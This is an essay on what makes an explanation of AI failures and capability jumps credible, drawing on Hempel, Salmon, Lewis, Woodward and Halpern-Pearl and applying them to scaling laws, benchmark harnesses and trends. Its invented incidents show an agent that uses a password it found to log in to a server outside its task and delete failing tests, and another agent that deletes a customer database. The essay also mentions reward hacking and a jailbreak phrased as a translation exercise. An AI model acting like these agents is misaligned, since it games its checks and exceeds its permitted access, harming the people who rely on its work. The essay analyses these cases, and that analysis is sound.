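# What counts as a credible explanation of AI failures and capability jumps

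## Explanations, incidents and capability jumps: the basic ideas

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is an account of why the system took a certain action, or why it can now do what earlier systems could not. Most such explanations concern incidents or capability jumps. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or took unauthorised action that could have caused it. A capability jump is a gain in measured ability that is much larger or faster than people expected from earlier results. Developers, investigators and critics all offer explanations of these events, and their explanations can differ even when nobody disputes what happened.

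Philosophers were studying what makes an answer explanatory long before AI existed. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024; XAI means explainable AI) traces this study to Aristotle, who distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* begins the modern debate with Carl Hempel, who proposed in the 1940s that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws.

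### Two questions with several right answers

In an invented incident, a company asks an AI agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) to fix its invoicing program so that a set of failing tests passes. The agent does not find the fault. It comes across an administrator's password in a log file, logs in to a server outside its task, and deletes the tests. The next morning's invoices are wrong. Why did the agent act outside its task?

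Three different explanations of the same incident can all be right. An engineer at the company may say that someone had left a password in the log. A researcher at the firm that built the model may say that training rewarded it for passing tests by any means. A manager may say that nobody checked the agent's changes before they took effect.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, borrows a case of this kind from Norwood Russell Hanson. To explain a road death, the physician cites multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes and the town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen denies that these are parts of a single answer. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and holds that a clear view would have prevented the accident, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and holds that better brakes would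 have prevented it. Van Fraassen writes that nobody can do both at once. This is a little too strong, because an investigator can consider the two changes in turn or together, but has to make clear which.

Capability jumps invite the same variety of explanations. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that this newer model scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in another. Why did the score rise so fast?

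The set-ups differ in their harness, the software around a model in a test, including prompts, tools, memory and limits. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the same standard harness, so the explanation for that gap must lie in the models. Memory explains why Astra, at its maximum setting for reasoning effort, scored 98.6% in the adapter but 62.7% outside it. Within the standard harness, Astra's score dropped to 17.5% at the low setting. The amount of reasoning seems to explain that drop, but more reasoning doesn't always bring a higher score, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off.

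The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, was between different models in different harnesses, so no single factor accounts for the gap. TNW pointed out both differences in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admitted that its own launch coverage had printed the two figures without a caveat.

### The explanandum and its contrast

Philosophers use "explanandum" to mean the fact that an explanation has to explain. A short question rarely specifies it fully. Van Fraassen's example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Hunger explains why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose it over other fruit. The contrast is the alternative in a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and the same words can carry several contrasts, depending on which word is stressed and who is in the conversation.

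In *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses contrasts to separate the causes that explain an event from those that do not. A peasant may blame an Indian famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government's failure to stock food. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton proposes looking for a cause that was present where the event happened and had no counterpart where it did not. Steroids explain why a sprinter beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat one who also took them. Lipton concedes that this account is too simple, because real cases seldom differ in only one respect. He leaves open what to say when several differences work together or against each other, which is the difficulty in explaining the gap between 99.9% and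 7.8%.

Van Fraassen holds that the right answer depends on who is asking. To keep explanation from becoming a matter of taste, he lets context choose only among factors that science already counts as relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that his formal theory puts no limit on relevance, so the position of the planets could "explain" the hour of a person's death. One can reply that accepted science rules the planets out. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, what counts as an explanation is mostly determined by science rather than by van Fraassen's theory, and the theory gives little guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but dispute whether it explains anything.

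The choice of contrast depends on interests in a much milder way. A person's interests determine which fact they want explained, but whether the answer is right still depends on the evidence. A firm can still evade a question by explaining a different contrast. The firm that built the agent might explain why the agent deleted tests on Tuesday and not on any earlier day (a password had turned up in the log). Its customers might want to know why this agent deleted tests when a competitor's agent, with access to the same password, did not. The firm's answer could be true without answering the customers' question.

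### Describing, predicting, justifying, blaming

Even a complete record of what an agent did only describes its behavior, without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a field guide to birds, which can be entirely accurate without explaining why a species looks or behaves as it does.

Predicting something is also different from explaining it. People can forecast a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses an example given by London: doctors could predict that aspirin would relieve pain, and they prescribed it for nearly a century without knowing how it works. Similarly, a steady upward trend in past benchmark scores may be enough to forecast the next score well without explaining why scores rise.

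When people say "explain yourself", they often want a justification, meaning reasons why the action was right. If the agent in the invented case writes that the tests were out of date, it has offered one. Even if the tests were out of date, that may not be why the agent deleted them. Blame is a separate matter, because it depends on a standard that somebody ought to have met. An investigator can establish that the password made the difference without showing whether the fault lies with the engineer who left it there, the manager who skipped the review or the firm that sold the agent.

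### How developers build and test agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

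The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A model rewarded whenever tests pass may learn to repair programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. Scores can also understate how well a model did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, "failed" by finding a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better.

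An agent consists of a model and a harness working in a loop. The harness gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results for the next step. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is text in which they reason before answering or acting. OpenAI trains its models to do this in private messages. The transcript is the complete record of one attempt, including its commands, results and reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the attempt, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

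Two runs of the same model on the same task can end differently. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and one different word near the start changes the text that the model uses to generate the rest. The agent's environment may also have changed between runs. This variation greatly reduces reliability over repeated attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

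Randomness also limits what anyone can explain. Suppose the invented agent deletes the tests in 30 out of 100 runs under identical conditions. It makes sense to ask why this happened in 30 runs rather than none, but there may be no reason other than chance that it happened in run 17 and not in run 18. Van Fraassen similarly argues that physics can explain why a uranium atom decayed, but not why it decayed at that particular moment.

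### True explanations and credible ones

An explanation is true if the facts it cites are correct and account for what it is meant to explain. It is credible if its audience has evidence to believe it. The company in the invented case might rerun its agent in private, find that the password made the difference, and announce this in two sentences. The announcement would be true, but a customer would have only the company's word for it, and a company has reasons to prefer blaming a stray password to admitting a flaw in how it supervises its agents. The transcript, the server's logs and the counts from the reruns would let the customer check. Careful investigators can also draw a wrong conclusion from good evidence, and that conclusion is credible until better evidence turns up.

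An explanation can be persuasive without being credible. Some software tools produce a heatmap, a picture that uses colour to mark the areas that most influenced a model's output. Durán and Jongsma, whose argument Buijsman examines, hold that a heatmap can persuade viewers without giving them any reason to think it matches the model's inner workings, and that checking one tool with another doesn't help because the second tool would need checking too. Buijsman grants the worry for simplified stand-ins, such as a linear approximation of the model, because the reasons for the stand-in's output may not be the reasons for the model's. But he rejects the claim that the checking would have to go on endlessly. He argues that a heatmap correctly shows which areas mattered but falls short because it does not show why. He seems right about the regress, at least for the simplest check, because changing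 one input and seeing whether the output changes requires no second tool to interpret the first.

A true statement can also mislead its audience. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a lender's AI system that rejects an applicant and gives a short employment contract as the reason. The contract was too short, but the system had learned from biased data and would have rejected the applicant because of their ethnicity even if the contract had been longer. McDonnell's remedy is to state the contrast being explained, which here is why the applicant was rejected rather than accepted. The short contract alone does not explain that.

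### Six forms of explanation

Even when the contrast is fixed, people may want different kinds of answer. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his son why the porch light is on. He needs to hear "We are expecting company", and a reply about the switch and the current would be impudent unless the two were rewiring the house. Ernest Nagel distinguished four patterns of explanation, which Mattioli and colleagues list as deductive, probabilistic, functional and genetic (tracing how an earlier state led to a later one). It is more useful to divide explanations of AI behaviour into six forms, all of which could be true of the invented incident at once.

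A covering-law explanation derives the event, or its high probability, from a general law and the conditions at the time. Suppose it is a law that agents with this kind of training nearly always tamper with tests when they are stuck and have access to them. This agent was stuck and had access, so the deletion was to be expected. The explanation works only if the supposed law is true and applies to this agent. If such agents tampered with tests in only 30 of 100 runs under these conditions, that would be evidence against the law.

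A causal explanation names what made the difference between the event happening and not happening. Here the company restores the server, removes the password from the log and runs the agent 200 times, and the agent never deletes the tests. When the company puts the password back, the agent deletes them in 60 of 200 runs. A controlled change like this is called an intervention, and this one shows that the password in the log made the difference.

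A mechanistic explanation shows how a model's internal parts and their interactions produce the behaviour. Researchers might find a pattern of internal activity that grows as the tests keep failing and that raises the probability of commands which edit test files. If the deletions stop when they suppress the pattern, they have some reason to think it plays the role they proposed.

People mostly explain one another's actions by motive, meaning what someone wanted and believed. On this view, the agent wanted a clean test report and believed deletion was an acceptable way to get one. A rival explanation is that the agent misread its instructions as permission. These two explanations do compete, and the chain of thought is the obvious place to look for evidence, though it may be incomplete. Philosophers and engineers also disagree about whether a language model has wants and beliefs at all.

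A process explanation traces the sequence of events leading to the outcome and supports each link with evidence. At 14:02 the first repair fails. At 14:31 the agent searches the logs, and at 14:33 the password appears in the results. An administrator login follows at 14:35, and a minute later the tests are gone. The transcript documents the agent's actions, and the server log confirms the login. A timeline can be accurate to the minute without showing which steps affected the outcome.

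A structural explanation cites standing arrangements, such as incentives or system design, that make a kind of outcome likely whatever event triggers it. In this case, the company's programs routinely write passwords into their logs, its agents can reach every server on the network, and its managers count finished repairs without checking how they were done. If this password had not been there, another agent on another job would probably have found a different one before long.

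## Explaining by general laws

The most influential modern theory of explanation by law, set out in Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is the event being explained. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. Heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms, and because it expands more than glass does, the column rises. The explanation combines general laws about how glass and mercury expand with facts about the occasion, such as the hot water and the glass tube. Anyone who accepts these laws and facts has to accept that the mercury will fall and then rise.

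### The deductive schema

In a deductive-nomological explanation ("nomological" means concerning laws), sentences C₁ to Cₖ state the conditions at the time, sentences L₁ to Lᵣ state general laws, and together they entail a sentence E that describes the event. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. E must follow logically from the premises. At least one premise must be a general law, and the derivation must fail without it. The premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true.

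Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the premises have strong evidence, but then an explanation could be correct in one decade and incorrect in the next. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, came to doubt that argument and defined separate terms. A potential explanation has the right form, whether or not its premises are true. A true explanation has the right form and true premises. An explanation is well confirmed to the extent that the evidence supports its premises, which can change as new evidence comes in.

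The same argument can serve as a prediction if somebody knows its premises before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have predicted what it explains. They call it incomplete to say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. By this standard, "the agent deleted the tests because it found a password" is also incomplete, since an agent can find a password and ignore it. It is still disputed whether such explanations need a law to complete them.

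### Statistical laws

Few generalisations about AI agents hold without exception. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* describes inductive-statistical explanation, which uses laws that allow exceptions. The law has the form P(G|F) = r, meaning that in the long run a proportion r of F cases are also G. A case that is F is therefore G with probability r. For example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and most patients who take it recover quickly. The law and the facts must still be true, and r must be close to 1, since otherwise the premises give no good reason to expect the outcome.

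Adding a true premise can ruin such an argument, which never happens in deductive logic. If Jones had a strain that resists penicillin, a quick recovery was improbable, and an equally good argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Hempel therefore required the law to take account of all known facts that bear on the outcome. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of requests for malicious code but complies with most of those phrased as translation exercises. The 99% figure can't explain why it refused a request phrased that way.

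Hempel's demand that an explanation make the event highly probable causes more trouble. Salmon recounts Michael Scriven's example of paresis, a late stage of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and the syphilis seems to explain it, yet only about a quarter of them do. Similarly, the invented agent deleted the tests in only 60 of 200 runs, even with the password in the log. Because deletion had a probability of only 0.3, Hempel's account can explain the 140 runs in which the agent left the tests alone but not the run that caused the incident.

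Hempel replied with the example of skin cancer after intense ultraviolet exposure. Most people who are exposed don't develop cancer, but perhaps some are sensitive to the radiation, and every sensitive person who is exposed does. At first the cancer itself may be the only evidence that a patient was sensitive, but researchers could later find an independent test. An investigator might similarly suppose that the 60 runs shared a hidden feature that made deletion certain. The transcripts may contain such a feature, but until somebody finds it, the supposition adds no information beyond the count. If the software picks tokens at random, there may be no such feature.

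Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, rejected the idea behind the requirement, that explaining an event means showing it was to be expected. He looked instead for factors that change the event's probability, whether or not the resulting probability is high. The password is such a factor, because it raised the probability of deletion from about 0 to 0.3. Salmon accepted the awkward consequence that the same facts explain the deletion when it happens and its absence when it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that statistical theories explain only the probabilities and never individual outcomes. This seems the better view for an agent that picks its words partly at random.

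### The flagpole, the barometer and the pills

Other counterexamples satisfy all of Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. A 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow must be 10 metres long, and this derivation explains its length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This derivation is equally valid, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Hempel's schema doesn't account for the direction of explanation.

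The falling barometer also fits the schema, if we assume it is a law that a storm follows every sharp drop in the reading. Low air pressure produces both the drop and the storm. Hempel discussed a medical parallel, the whitish spots inside the cheeks that precede the other symptoms of measles. He suspected it was not a law that measles follows the spots, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. Similarly, if models that do well on one coding benchmark usually do well on another, the first score predicts the second. But a developer can raise the first score alone by training a model on that benchmark's questions, so the first score doesn't explain the second.

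Salmon also describes a man who takes his wife's birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes them regularly becomes pregnant, so his not becoming pregnant follows from a true generalisation, but the pills had nothing to do with it. Salmon's point is that an irrelevant premise does no harm to an argument but ruins an explanation. Claims about safeguards can go wrong in this way. Suppose a developer tells an agent to stay off other servers and also gives it no network connection. Agents under both restrictions never log in to other servers, but the instruction may have contributed nothing, since they had no connection to use.

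The usual diagnosis is that these arguments fail to cite causes. Hempel could not just require the premises to cite a cause, because he wanted to define causes in terms of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two responses: keep the demand for laws and add something to it, or give up the idea that explaining something means showing that it was to be expected.

### Deriving a model's loss

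Scaling laws are the closest thing AI research has to exact general laws. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data or computing power. Researchers measure this error as loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text. A loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%, while a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

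Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula at the company DeepMind:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the loss added because the model and its training data are finite.

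DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the penalty for size is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the penalty for data is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding both penalties to the formula's constant, 1.69, gives a loss of 1.94. This calculation has the form of a deductive-nomological explanation, in which the formula is the law, the values of N and D are the conditions, and the loss is the event being explained.

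In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024) reconstructed data from a plot in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. Its individual terms differ greatly from those in the published formula, though their sum is nearly the same.

| For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
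|---|---|---|
| Loss that would remain in any case | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Drop in loss from doubling the parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Drop in loss from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

A formula can predict a total accurately and still divide it wrongly among the factors. The 2022 coefficients forecast the loss almost as well as the new ones, but using them to explain why the loss was not lower would have given a wrong answer. In the old fit, limited data accounted for about two thirds of the avoidable loss, and more text would have helped considerably more than a larger model. In the new fit, limited data and limited model size account for nearly equal shares.

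The formula can also be used backwards, to derive a model's size from its loss. Given the 2022 coefficients, 1.4 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.9367, subtracting 1.69 and the data penalty from the loss leaves 0.0835. This must equal 406.4/N^0.34, so N is about 70 billion. (Rounding the loss to 1.94 first would give about 62 billion, because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in size.) An outsider could use this method to estimate a model's size when its developer keeps it secret. But the loss doesn't explain the size, because engineers fixed the number of parameters before training produced the loss. They may have chosen 70 billion because they were aiming at a certain loss, but then the aim explains the size, and they would have had that aim even if training had failed. This is the flagpole problem again, since nothing in the equation rules out the backward derivation.

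### Law, summary or consequence of a theory

Even the forward derivation explains the loss only if the formula is a law. Hempel insisted that a law does more than summarize a finite set of data. A law about heating gases, for example, also applies to gas that nobody has heated yet. By contrast, "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be true, but it doesn't explain why any one member is bald or give a reason to think that a new member would have been bald.

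Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, shows that a statement can have all four features by which Hempel and Oppenheim tried to recognise lawlike statements, and still not be lawlike. The features are universal form, unlimited scope, no mention of particular objects and only purely qualitative terms. Suppose that no sphere of gold anywhere weighs more than 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does either. Both statements have all four features. But a uranium sphere of that weight is physically impossible, because a few kilograms are enough for a runaway chain reaction, whereas nobody has happened to make the gold one. Philosophers still don't agree on what distinguishes laws from accidental truths.

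The Chinchilla formula has some of the features of a law. DeepMind fitted it to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and then applied it to one with 70 billion. The formula can also be used to estimate the loss of models that nobody trained. For example, the 2022 fit gives a loss of 1.91 for a version of Chinchilla trained on twice the data. A formula that only summarized the 400 training runs would not support either use. But its constants, such as 406.4 and 0.28, are specific to one kind of network and one collection of text.

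This need not disqualify the formula. Galileo's law of falling bodies refers to the Earth, but Hempel and Oppenheim admit it as a derived law because it follows very nearly from Newton's theory, given the Earth's mass and radius. A scaling law could also count as a derived law if its coefficients followed from a deeper theory and facts about the network and the text. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) offer one candidate for such a theory in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, which derives the exponent for model size from the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023) offer another in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which assumes that models learn separate pieces of knowledge in order of usefulness, and that this usefulness falls off in a regular way. Both theories predict the same type of curve, so observing that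 curve isn't enough to tell which is right.

For now the formula most resembles the generalisations of biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Mendel's law of segregation, by which each of two variants of a gene has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg cell. Biologists often use it to explain things, even though it has known exceptions. Some philosophers call such generalisations laws, while others disagree and conclude that explanations don't always need laws. On either view, anyone who uses a scaling law to explain a result should state the range of models and data for which it holds.

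### From loss to a particular ability

A correct law about loss would still not explain why a model can do something new. Loss is an average over all the text, and one ability may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer of a long multiplication. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, it would have learned to multiply perfectly, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00005, which is much smaller than the formula's fitting error. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ completely in arithmetic.

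Deriving the ability would require a second law connecting loss with performance on the task. That law might hold for one family of models and fail for another trained on different text. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also change what a model does without following the pretraining formula. The need for a second law is more obvious when an ability appears suddenly, because the loss curve is smooth. "It has the ability because it is bigger" leaves out this law, so it is as incomplete as the explanation of the burst tyre.

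### A trend offered as a law

People often explain a new result by saying that it is on trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. It tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024.

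The differences are large. Starting from a model with a horizon of one hour, the trend since 2019 gives a horizon of 3.6 hours a year later, the trend since 2023 gives 6.9 hours and the trend since 2024 gives 17.4 hours. A new model with a horizon of seven hours would then be well ahead of the first trend, on the second and far behind the third. The figures also depend on how testers score the tasks. Anyone who calls a result "on trend" has to say which trend, and why its starting date is the right one. A change in how developers built models around that date would be a good reason, but then that change would explain the result, rather than the trend.

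The trend line contains only dates and horizons, and time passing doesn't improve a model. The trend also depends on what a few companies chose to build and release. The line doesn't show what the horizons would have been if those companies had spent half as much on computing power.

Replying that a result is on trend can still be useful. Salmon discusses an example from Sylvain Bromberger, who imagines someone asking why a certain live oak keeps its leaves in winter. "All live oaks do" is a proper response, but Bromberger holds that it rejects the question rather than answering it. The questioner wrongly thought this tree was unusual. Similarly, a well-chosen trend can show that a supposed capability jump was no larger than earlier results gave reason to expect. The trend does not explain why horizons have been growing at all, or why they have grown at that speed.

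### Do these schemas fit neural networks?

Hempel's schema suits some older AI well. Mattioli and colleagues mention MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs by applying explicit rules, so its advice followed from the rules and the facts of the case. A neural network, the type of program behind today's language models, has no explicit rules of this kind. It passes numbers through many layers of simple calculations, and training sets the weights, which determine how strongly one number affects the next.

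Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that this makes no difference. They apply Hempel's two schemas, and two later accounts based on causes and mechanisms, to neural networks unchanged. Their central claim is that complexity never makes something explainable unexplainable. If an event follows from a law, it also follows from a hundred laws that jointly entail that law. The second argument is harder to grasp, but it has the same form. To explain why a network labelled an image as it did, they would list the input values, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable label, and then deduce the label from these.

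Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" only means whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown. He thinks it is false if the thesis means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output, because nobody can trace how the input features relate to the output through so many interacting calculations. He adds that nobody can verify the weights, because very different sets of weights can perform equally well.

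Neither argument against the deductive schema is convincing. A derivation too long for anyone to follow is still a derivation, and Erasmus and colleagues say they are not judging how good such explanations are. The existence of equally good sets of weights shows that one can't work out a network's weights from its training data, but its developer doesn't have to, because the weights are in a file. Customers of a company that keeps the file secret do face an obstacle, but it limits what they can check, not whether a true explanation exists.

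Páez's objection about generality is much stronger. A list of weights describes one particular object, and Hempel denied that a finite list of particular facts could be a law. Erasmus and colleagues could treat the weights as conditions instead of laws. But then the label would follow from the weights and the input by arithmetic alone, and Hempel's schema requires the derivation to depend on a general law of nature. They could add such a law, for example that chips of a certain design carry out the calculations in their instructions. This would formally satisfy the schema, but the law would be the same for every output of every network on those chips.

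They use the statistical schema to derive the network's overall accuracy from facts about training, which they treat as statistical laws, whereas Hempel wanted to explain single outcomes. Páez is right that knowing the network is reliable doesn't show how it reached a particular result. He also says that a trained network doesn't behave randomly, which is true of the image classifier but not of most language models in use. In those models, the weights and the prompt determine only the probability of each output, so a statistical explanation is the natural one.

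Páez objects to the two causal accounts on the grounds that a network is a mathematical object, and that talk of signals passing between its "neurons" is only an analogy. He admits that the hardware works by causes but sees no way to match its physical processes to the network's calculations. This goes too far, since engineers design chips so that the two correspond. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that the existing accounts fail for deep networks, but attributes this to the theories of explanation rather than to the networks. Páez would give up the word "explanation" here and ask whether people understand a system well enough to use it successfully.

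Erasmus and colleagues seem right that complexity is no barrier to deduction. Their example also shows how little a deduction can explain. Given a complete list of the invented agent's weights and everything it read, we could deduce the probability that it deletes the tests. The password would be in that list among billions of other numbers, but nothing would mark it as the thing that mattered.

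## Finding what made the difference

One way to pick out the password from everything else the agent read is to ask what would have happened without it. The company in the invented incident found out by rerunning the agent. Several philosophers have built theories of causation on such comparisons. They have also found cases where the obvious comparison gives the wrong answer, some of which resemble common AI incidents.

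### What would have happened without it

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis published in 1973. Under this theory, an event causally depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier event.

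Lewis judges counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "Without the password, the agent would not have deleted the tests" is true if some world with no password and no deletion is closer to the actual world than any world with no password and a deletion. The closest worlds usually share the actual past until just before the event, then depart from it by one small change. So an investigator should imagine the password missing from the log that afternoon, with everything earlier unchanged.

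Keeping the past fixed shows why the drop in a barometer's reading does not cause the storm that follows. The air pressure fell before the reading did, so if the needle had jammed, the storm would still have come. Lewis rules out reasoning backward that if the reading had not dropped, the pressure must have stayed high and no storm would have come.

Lewis later extended the theory to events that involve chance. In this version, one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. The password clearly counts as a cause, even though most runs with it ended without a deletion, because Lewis, unlike Hempel, doesn't require a cause to make the outcome probable. He also came to accept absences as causes, as when plants die because a gardener failed to water them. This matters for explaining incidents because many explanations cite a missing safeguard.

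### Causes as things one could change

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causes by possible experiments instead of possible worlds. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. An intervention must set the value of X, override whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. Suppose the engineer who removes the password also clears the agent's notes. If the deletions stop, nobody can tell which change was responsible, because clearing the notes could have stopped them on its own.

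For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, because shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole's height. A man who takes birth-control pills would not become pregnant if he stopped, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models, scoring explanations by how well they predict the effects of changes to the prompt.

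Critics object that Woodward's definition is circular because it defines an intervention in terms of causes. He replies that he is not trying to reduce causation to something else, and that one can test whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer. That seems right, but the experimenter does need to know a good deal about other causes, especially what else the intervention changes. Researchers often lack this knowledge about language models.

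It is also easy to ask about the wrong counterfactual. Learning what would have followed from a different choice doesn't show what produced the actual one. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) discusses a vehicle that took road A and infers that it did so to save time, because another road might have made the journey longer. But the other road might also have been steeper or noisier. To test whether the vehicle chose road A to save time, one would have to make road A the slower route and see whether the vehicle still took it.

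### Two missing safeguards

In another invented incident, an agent issues a command that deletes a customer database. Someone has switched off the filter for dangerous commands, and the duty engineer is absent. Whether either of these caused the loss depends on how the safeguards were meant to work.

Suppose that either safeguard alone could have stopped the command, the filter by blocking it or the engineer by refusing to approve it. The data would then have survived if either had been in place, so both absences pass what lawyers call the "but for" test and are joint causes of the loss.

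Now suppose the filter only pauses a suspicious command and alerts the engineer, who can cancel it. If nobody answers, the command runs. Restoring only the filter would not have saved the data, because nobody was there to answer, and bringing back only the engineer would not have saved it either, because no alert would have arrived. The loss is overdetermined. By the "but for" test, neither absence caused it, although the data would have survived if both safeguards had been in place.

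The test fails in another way if the filter blocks commands by itself and the engineer's job is instead to cancel an old clean-up program that is due to wipe the same database at 15:00. The agent's command deletes the data at 14:36. The engineer hasn't cancelled the clean-up program, so it runs at 15:00 but has nothing left to delete. If the filter had been on, the clean-up program would have deleted the data anyway, so the missing filter fails the "but for" test. Yet the agent's command did the damage, and the filter would have stopped it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the agent's command deleted the data before the clean-up program could.

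The customers want to know why they lost their data, regardless of the exact time. Asking why the data were gone at 14:40 could rescue the test, because the filter would still have made a difference then, but anything that delayed the deletion by a minute would also count as a cause of it.

Lewis proposed tracing a chain of events, each depending on the one before. In a standard example of pre-emption, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire when he sees the other shoot. Once the bullet is in the air, no second shot is coming, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the shooter. The chain breaks in the database case because the clean-up program was still due to run at 15:00, so the loss the next morning did not depend on the agent's deletion.

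### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. His version works in four steps:

1. List the relevant variables and write an equation for how each depends on the others.
2. Check that the supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
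3. Change the supposed cause and see whether the outcome disappears. While doing so, one may hold any other variables at the values they actually had.
4. Drop any part of the supposed cause that the result doesn't need. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.

For the case with the clean-up program, let F be 1 if the filter is on and E be 1 if the engineer is present. A is 1 if the agent's command deletes the data, C is 1 if the clean-up program does, and G is 1 if the data are gone by morning. Then:

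A = 1 − F

C = (1 − E) × (1 − A)

G = the larger of A and C

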